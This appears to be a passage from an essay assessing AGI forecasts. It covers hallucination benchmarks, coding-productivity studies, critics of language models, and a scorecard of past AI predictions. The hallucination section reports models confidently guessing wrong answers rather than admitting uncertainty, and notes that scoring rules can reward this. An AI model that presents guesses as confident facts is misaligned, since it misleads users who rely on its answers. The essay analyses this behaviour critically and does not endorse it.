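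METR's recent measurements suggest that models can do week-long tasks without permanent learning, so this weakness may matter less than it seems. It matters more in jobs where a person's value comes mostly from years of experience. It is also the weakness most closely tied to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that models can now acquire some skills efficiently within a session, but keeping those skills is a separate problem. The 2025 experiments are evidence that researchers can reduce that problem, though they had not solved it by then.

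### How often do models guess?

A wrong answer does more harm when the model sounds sure of it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that measures a model's knowledge separately from its behavior when it doesn't know the answer. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, in fields such as law, health and software, that normally only an expert could answer. One asks for the energy content of a kind of coal to one decimal place. The models can't search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to decline than to be wrong.

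Another AI model then sorts the answers into four groups. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. It is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. "Guessing" is a slightly loose word here, since a model may also have learned something false.

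| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

These figures don't measure how often a model is wrong overall. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and 60 percent of the rest incorrectly. Per hundred questions, it gives 12 wrong answers and leaves eight questions unanswered. A second model that answers only 40 percent correctly and 20 percent of the rest incorrectly also gives 12 wrong answers, but it leaves 48 questions unanswered. Most people would prefer the first model, although its hallucination rate is three times as high.

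Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67, so it must have answered about 12 percent incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up around 57 percent of the questions it didn't get right (12 out of 21), which is its hallucination rate.

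A year earlier the best models were much worse. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it gave wrong answers to nearly half of all the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, so the scores from the two years can't be compared exactly. But the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

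The best reply to the skeptics is that guessing partly reflects what developers reward. Jackson and colleagues cite research that blames the way most benchmarks are scored. If a model thinks it has a probability p of being right, and a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns zero. The model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, as in the net score, a guess earns

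p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and the model should answer only when p is more than one half. Developers who trained and tested models by the second rule would presumably get fewer guesses. Google's models show that a leading company can reach a rate of 4 percent with the same general methods as its rivals.

However, a model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining too often. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and in 2025 its net score of zero would have placed it fourth out of 36 models. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8 percent. Employers want a model that answers many questions correctly and declines the ones it would get wrong, and no model clearly leads on both. Fable has the best net score because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it often guesses on the rest.

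The test also makes models look less reliable than they are in practice, where they can usually look things up. But a single invented fact can spoil a long piece of work. In its test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit for a document that meets every other requirement but contains an important false statement. A law firm would probably be just as strict, and would pay someone to check every document as long as the errors were hard to spot.

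### More code, but how much more software?

AI is stronger at programming than at any other common kind of paid work, so programming is a good place to look for large effects. Two studies from 2026 found such effects, but both also give reasons for caution.

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Another study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the study found no increase in the share that the company later reversed.

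A skeptic might take the gap between 180 and 30 percent as a sign that most of the extra code is worthless. Some of it may be. But a simple calculation gives a gap like this even if the code is just as good as before. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changes. Releases then come out

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/2.8)

times as fast. This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. So the result is what we would expect if writing code were a little over a third of the job, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it made up the rest. The authors' figure of 180 percent is the top of their range, so the true share might well be larger.

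The study of 802 developers weakens the complaint about quality without settling it. The company had told developers to produce more pull requests, and an easy way to do that is to split the work into smaller, safer pieces that colleagues rarely have to reverse. If the total doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversed changes also doubles. Someone also has to review every pull request, which is slow because people still have to take responsibility for the result.

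*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through the economy. The last step is slow because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganize, and regulators and courts have to adapt. Similarly, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

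Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of inferring usefulness from tests. GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. This claim about ability is easy to confuse with the claim about slow adoption. A diagnostic program that misses too many sick patients is limited by its ability, even if it scores well on a benchmark, whereas the obstacle is adoption if a hospital doesn't use the program because its doctors haven't been trained to use it.

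Household robots are limited mostly by ability, since a robot that fails at nearly half its chores wouldn't sell well even to keen buyers. Driverless cars are limited by both ability and slow adoption. Waymo still helps its cars every 200 miles, but it also had to wait for permission to expand in California. Its cars there could have driven more people than they did, since nearly 48 percent of their miles in the third quarter carried no passenger. Programmers are increasingly held back by the rest of the organization, although AI that could review code as reliably as a senior engineer would remove much of this obstacle. Slow adoption therefore often reflects a missing ability elsewhere in the process.

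Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the disagreement in AGI forecasts comes from people predicting different things, such as the technical ability, its use in the economy, or the transformation of society. In a survey they cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time adoption takes. But the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap probably has more to do with how sensitive such answers are to the wording of a question.

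Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against the hardware-parity camp's main claim than against predictions of sudden economic change. Moravec and Bostrom predicted when machines would have certain abilities, and a machine can have an ability that few people use. The argument also applies poorly to AI companies' own research, where the people who build the models are the first to use them and don't need anyone's permission.

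### What do the critics think is missing?

The best-known critics agree that scaling up language models won't be enough by itself, but they disagree about whether researchers can add what is missing or will have to start again with a different approach.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to start again. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, mainly from video. He has long called language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One of his arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, so:

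16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information to provide the understanding of the world that small children get from looking and touching. The comparison is suggestive, but a byte from the eye is less informative than a byte of text, since most of what we see hardly changes from one moment to the next. People blind from birth also grow up just as intelligent with far less sensory data.

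Another of LeCun's arguments has held up poorly. He reasoned that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of n words is right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as answers get longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 words would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right. Reasoning models now write much longer chains of thought than that and still reach correct proofs. The formula applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake, but models can learn to notice mistakes and go back.

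Richard Sutton is a less expected critic, because many people cite his "bitter lesson" in favor of language models. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that these models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, and learns from what happens. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be one more example of researchers relying too much on human knowledge. Developers have since moved some way in his direction by using more reinforcement learning. But they still begin with human text, and they stop the learning when they release the model, while Sutton thinks an agent should never stop learning.

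Gary Marcus argues that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs, and with a reliable model of the world. He thinks they invent facts because they lack these things. His position is closer to current practice than his tone suggests. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated his approach, because they did better when they could write and run code. The leading models now do this constantly, and some write proofs that a separate program checks. If Marcus is right about what neural networks lack, companies have been adding it for some time, which ought to make AGI look closer.

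Brooks is mainly concerned with machines' physical abilities. At the start of 2026 he predicted that robot hands in practical use would still be far inferior to human ones after 2036. This could be true even if AI outdid people at all office work by then. Poor dexterity would count against AGI only if the definition includes physical tasks, and many definitions don't.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and, like LeCun, has a company to promote, accepts much of this criticism but is more optimistic. In interviews in late 2025 and early 2026, he called today's models uneven and said they need continual learning, better long-term planning and a better understanding of the physical world, among other things. He still expects larger language models to be at least a key part of AGI, perhaps with one or two further breakthroughs, and he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50 percent.

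Hassabis and LeCun name several of the same gaps, but Hassabis would fill them by adding to a system that already works, while LeCun sees them as reasons to build on a different foundation. The record since 2020 slightly favors Hassabis's approach, because reasoning, tool use and longer memory all came as extensions of language models. Learning permanently from experience may be harder to add, because it requires changing the model's weights, which developers now leave fixed while a model is in use.

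A critic can be sure that language models are a dead end without expecting a long wait for human-level AI. LeCun guessed in 2024 that getting his own approach to work would take years, if not a decade, and several of those years have now passed. Critics and supporters of language models disagree less about when human-level AI will arrive than about the models themselves.

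## Which camp has forecast better?

We can score a forecast only if it was made beforehand and events could prove it wrong, and a date makes this much easier. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, forecasts made ten or more years ahead are often too imprecise to judge. Many claims about AI can be scored, though. The optimists have mostly been wrong about dates, and the skeptics about particular abilities.

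### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

One of the forecasts skeptics quote most often is Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do all the work people do by 1980. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

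In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that people often exaggerate how bold the forecasts were. He doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. That is a weak reason for doubt, since a person can have a comparative advantage in a job while being worse at it than a machine, as long as the machine's lead is larger in other jobs. Simon also wrote that the technology would be capable of any work. There is better reason to doubt a famous forecast attributed to Minsky. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

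Some in the field were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer. It had not arrived by 2022, 50 years after the survey, so about three-fifths of them expected it too early.

Two funding slumps followed the optimism. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine could yet translate general scientific text, and the US government stopped paying for machine translation. After a critical report in 1973, the British government ended its support for AI at all but two universities, and the US Defense Department also cut back. Mitchell calls this the first AI winter, although the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes." Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply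 rules written by human specialists. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. But expert systems often failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and a second winter began in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Muehlhauser thinks the second boom was mostly about useful narrow products, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

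Simon, Shannon and Minsky did not base their forecasts on the brain's computing power. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the 1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory, about a ten-billionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Moravec's argument implies that these forecasts would fail, so their failure is not evidence against the hardware-parity camp, though it is evidence that AI researchers can be overconfident.

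I. J. Good was closer to that camp. He reasoned that a small lizard is held back by its small brain, and that engineers who could build a lizard's intelligence could build a baby's by spending much more. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen by 1978 and cost about $500 million. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

### How have the hardware forecasters done?

Moravec's and Bostrom's forecasts for supercomputers were fairly accurate about when the hardware would arrive. Their method has been less accurate when forecasters use it to predict what people will do with that hardware.

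Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 separate predictions. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them in random order, allowing two extra years for a prediction to come true. They judged 27 percent true, 15 percent weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider the combined 42 percent true or weakly true impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of exponential trends deserves more trust than his judgment, since someone who marks himself that generously is not learning much from his mistakes.

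Elon Musk made a bolder version of the argument in 2024, in remarks that Marcus quotes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk said that the hardware available for AI was growing at least tenfold a year and that, with progress in software as well, AI would become smarter than any one person in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, rates his prediction as mostly false.

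An error of a few years is more forgivable in a forecast made two decades ahead than in one made a year ahead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. It hasn't on most definitions, but if it does by 2030, his error will be small for a forecast made so early.

Some short-range predictions also missed narrowly. One, made at 60 percent confidence, was that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The same review marks it as false. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

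### What did Dreyfus and Mitchell predict?

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's 1965 paper astoundingly prescient. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he identified ambiguous language and the importance of context as serious obstacles for computers. But he was wrong to treat these obstacles as limits. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata." Digital computers can now translate, hold conversations and help prove theorems.

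Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1965 could reasonably have disbelieved Dreyfus, since he was an outsider who contradicted the experts and relied mainly on his own judgment. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive, though he isn't confident. Dreyfus's views turned out to be a good guide to the next ten years but not to the next sixty.

Mitchell made few testable predictions. In 2021 she wrote that the cycle of AI springs and winters was "likely to continue." There has been no winter in the five years since, but she gave no date. Her statement that charades was far beyond AI described the systems of 2021, so later progress can't refute it.

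### Marcus's bets

Marcus has been much more willing to commit himself. In May 2022, after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* with five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a movie and accurately explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
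- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to bet $100,000, and the stake grew to $500,000 as others joined him. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

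The claim about proofs now looks doubtful. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This doesn't strictly refute Marcus, because it was one new proof rather than an arbitrary selection from the literature. But it would be surprising if AI could help with that and still fail at ordinary published proofs in 2029. The claim about cooking looks much more likely to hold, given how little robots could do in a kitchen in early 2026. As of January 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave AI a 96 percent chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's milestones before 2030 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

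Marcus has done better over short periods. In 2024, in *superhuman agi is not nigh*, he listed things ordinary people do that he seriously doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. One was to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores show he was right about the deadline, but within months a model was beating most levels of those small games in fewer moves than a typical person. Although commercial games are far more complicated, anyone who took his correct prediction to mean AI was far from learning new games would have been misled.

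In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 as correct. He graded these himself, as Kurzweil did his own, and some pessimistic predictions are very easy to get right. If AGI had a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, someone who predicted every January that it wouldn't arrive that year would be right 95 percent of the time without knowing anything about AI. For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that home robots would be mostly demonstrations, which fits what has happened so far.

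His most carefully worded bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses and Marcus pays $2,000, so Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning, p, satisfies:

2,000p > 20,000(1 − p), or p > 10/11 ≈ 91%

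Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance in January 2025. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, with little or no human involvement. AI can miss only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three.

The Riemann proof probably doesn't count toward the bet. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months. Excluding the proof on those grounds is a fair reading of the bet, but it means Marcus could win even while AI helps produce discoveries that few people expected this decade.

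### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has promised to review it every year until 2050. Most of them name a year before which something will not happen. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, he scores seven more of them ahead of time. He counts six as correct and admits that the other, that tourist flights to the edge of space would become more than weekly by 2026, was too optimistic. Two of the six concern robots, and both look right. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people physical help with several kinds of task, and that nobody would deploy one that carries a package from a van into a house.

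In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic." For example, he had expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and he doesn't think today's language models qualify.

The format of Brooks's predictions makes them easier to get right than they look. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the predicted event happens in 2028 or 2128. He can therefore be wrong by being too pessimistic, but not by being too optimistic, except where he also gave a latest date.

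Brooks is also inconsistent about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Most people would say Waymo already runs such services in several cities. Brooks still treats the prediction as open, apparently because Waymo's staff can help the cars remotely. But he now agrees to count these services toward another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. By this looser standard, the 2032 prediction has already failed. The 50-city prediction still looks likely to hold, since Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026 and would need to more than triple that number by the end of 2027.

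Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He credits himself with a correct prediction because of language models, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. This is generous, because language models are deep neural networks. Under stricter scoring, the prediction would remain open until the end of 2027.

The predictions that matter most for general intelligence remain open and will be the hardest to judge. Brooks expects no AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands its own existence as a six-year-old understands people before 2050.

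### Are experts any good at this?

Armstrong and colleagues analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from 1950 to 2012 and collected by other researchers. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. When dates after 2100 were left out, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'.

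We can infer something about accuracy from this spread even before human-level AI arrives. For any set of forecasts,

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average forecast − true date)²

The last term can't be negative, so the experts' typical error, measured this way, will be at least 26 years whatever the true date is. But a similar spread doesn't show that experts and non-experts are equally accurate, because the two groups could be scattered around different dates. AI Impacts also published a note about an error in the 2012 paper behind these results, so the comparison deserves some caution. The sample isn't very diverse either. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

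Experts do well in fields where they soon learn whether they were right. A chess player finds out within hours, while someone who predicts AGI in 2050 may never find out. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress that takes only hard work on known methods, which they call grind, from progress that takes insight. People can predict grind fairly well, and Moore's law is the best example. Armstrong and colleagues considered insight harder to predict, and in 2014 they gave the example of when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

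*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Marcus notes that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it. Perhaps enough laborious work can sometimes replace insight, which would support the hardware-parity camp's view.

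In a single survey, AI researchers predicted some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts for particular tasks with the outcomes. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but robots still have trouble folding jeans.

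In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) cites a large review of past technology forecasts, which found that extrapolating measured trends was usually more accurate than expert judgment. This favors the hardware-parity camp's general method. Yet he gives very little weight to forecasts based on the brain's computing power, partly because nobody knows what that power is and because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Many experts had probably seen Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, so their agreement with the hardware forecasts is not independent support.

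### What do forecasters expect now?

Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest recent survey of AI researchers in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. The median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues report that these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The respondents answered before reasoning models existed, so these dates are a poor guide to what they would answer at the end of 2026.

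The answers depend on the definition used, and even with the same definition, framing the question differently can move the date by 10 to 15 years. Earlier surveys used easier targets. A survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, published in 2014, asked the 100 most cited AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050.

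A definition should also specify a price. Muehlhauser suggests counting a machine as human-level if it can learn 95 percent of occupations within six months and costs no more than 10,000 times as much as a human worker. If the cost fell only because hardware got cheaper, by a factor of ten every four years, a machine at that limit would take 16 years to become as cheap as the worker. Two forecasters who disagree only about the price could therefore give dates 16 years apart.

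Most of the recent forecasts are much earlier than the survey's. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and compute-based models pointed to the 2030s in early 2026, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Forecasts on Metaculus had moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Kurzweil still expects human-level AI in 2029, and Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation puts the median date for superintelligence in late 2028. These forecasts are not independent, because the forecasters read the same benchmarks and often each other's work.

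The hardware-parity camp has the best long-range record on computing power, but its main dates for human-level AI, 2028 (Moravec, writing in 1988) and 2029 (Kurzweil), have not yet arrived. The skeptics have forecast better on robots and on what would not happen within a year or two. Their worst predictions were that computers would never be able to do certain things, or would not be able to do them for many years.

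| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work by 1980 | Still not true | Much too early |
| Shannon, 1961: something like a science fiction robot by 1976 | Did not happen | Much too early |
| Good, 1962: human-level AI and an explosion in science by 1978 | Did not happen | Much too early |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers may be near their limit | They now converse and help prove theorems | Mistook an obstacle for a limit |
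| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | Did not happen | Too early, and vague |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2004 to 2008 | Reached in 2005 | None |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 172 predictions about 2009 | 42% of assessments true or weakly true | Often too specific |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo runs them, with remote help | Too late, on the usual meaning of "driverless" |
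| Brooks, 2018: no robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks before 2028 | None in use | Probably none |
| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI by 2052 (median) | Open | Probably too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster |
| Mitchell, 2021: AI winters likely to continue | None since | No date, so not yet testable |
| Marcus, 2022: no AI able to convert arbitrary proofs in 2029 | Open, but the Riemann proof is in Lean | Probably too pessimistic |
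| Marcus, 2022: no AI able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen in 2029 | Open | None so far |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one person in 2025 | Mostly false | Too early |
| Marcus, 2024: no AI able to master almost any new video game by the end of 2025 | Correct | None, though AI mastered small new games within nine months |
| Forecasters, November 2026: Riemann hypothesis proved in 2035 | Proved that month | Nine years too late |
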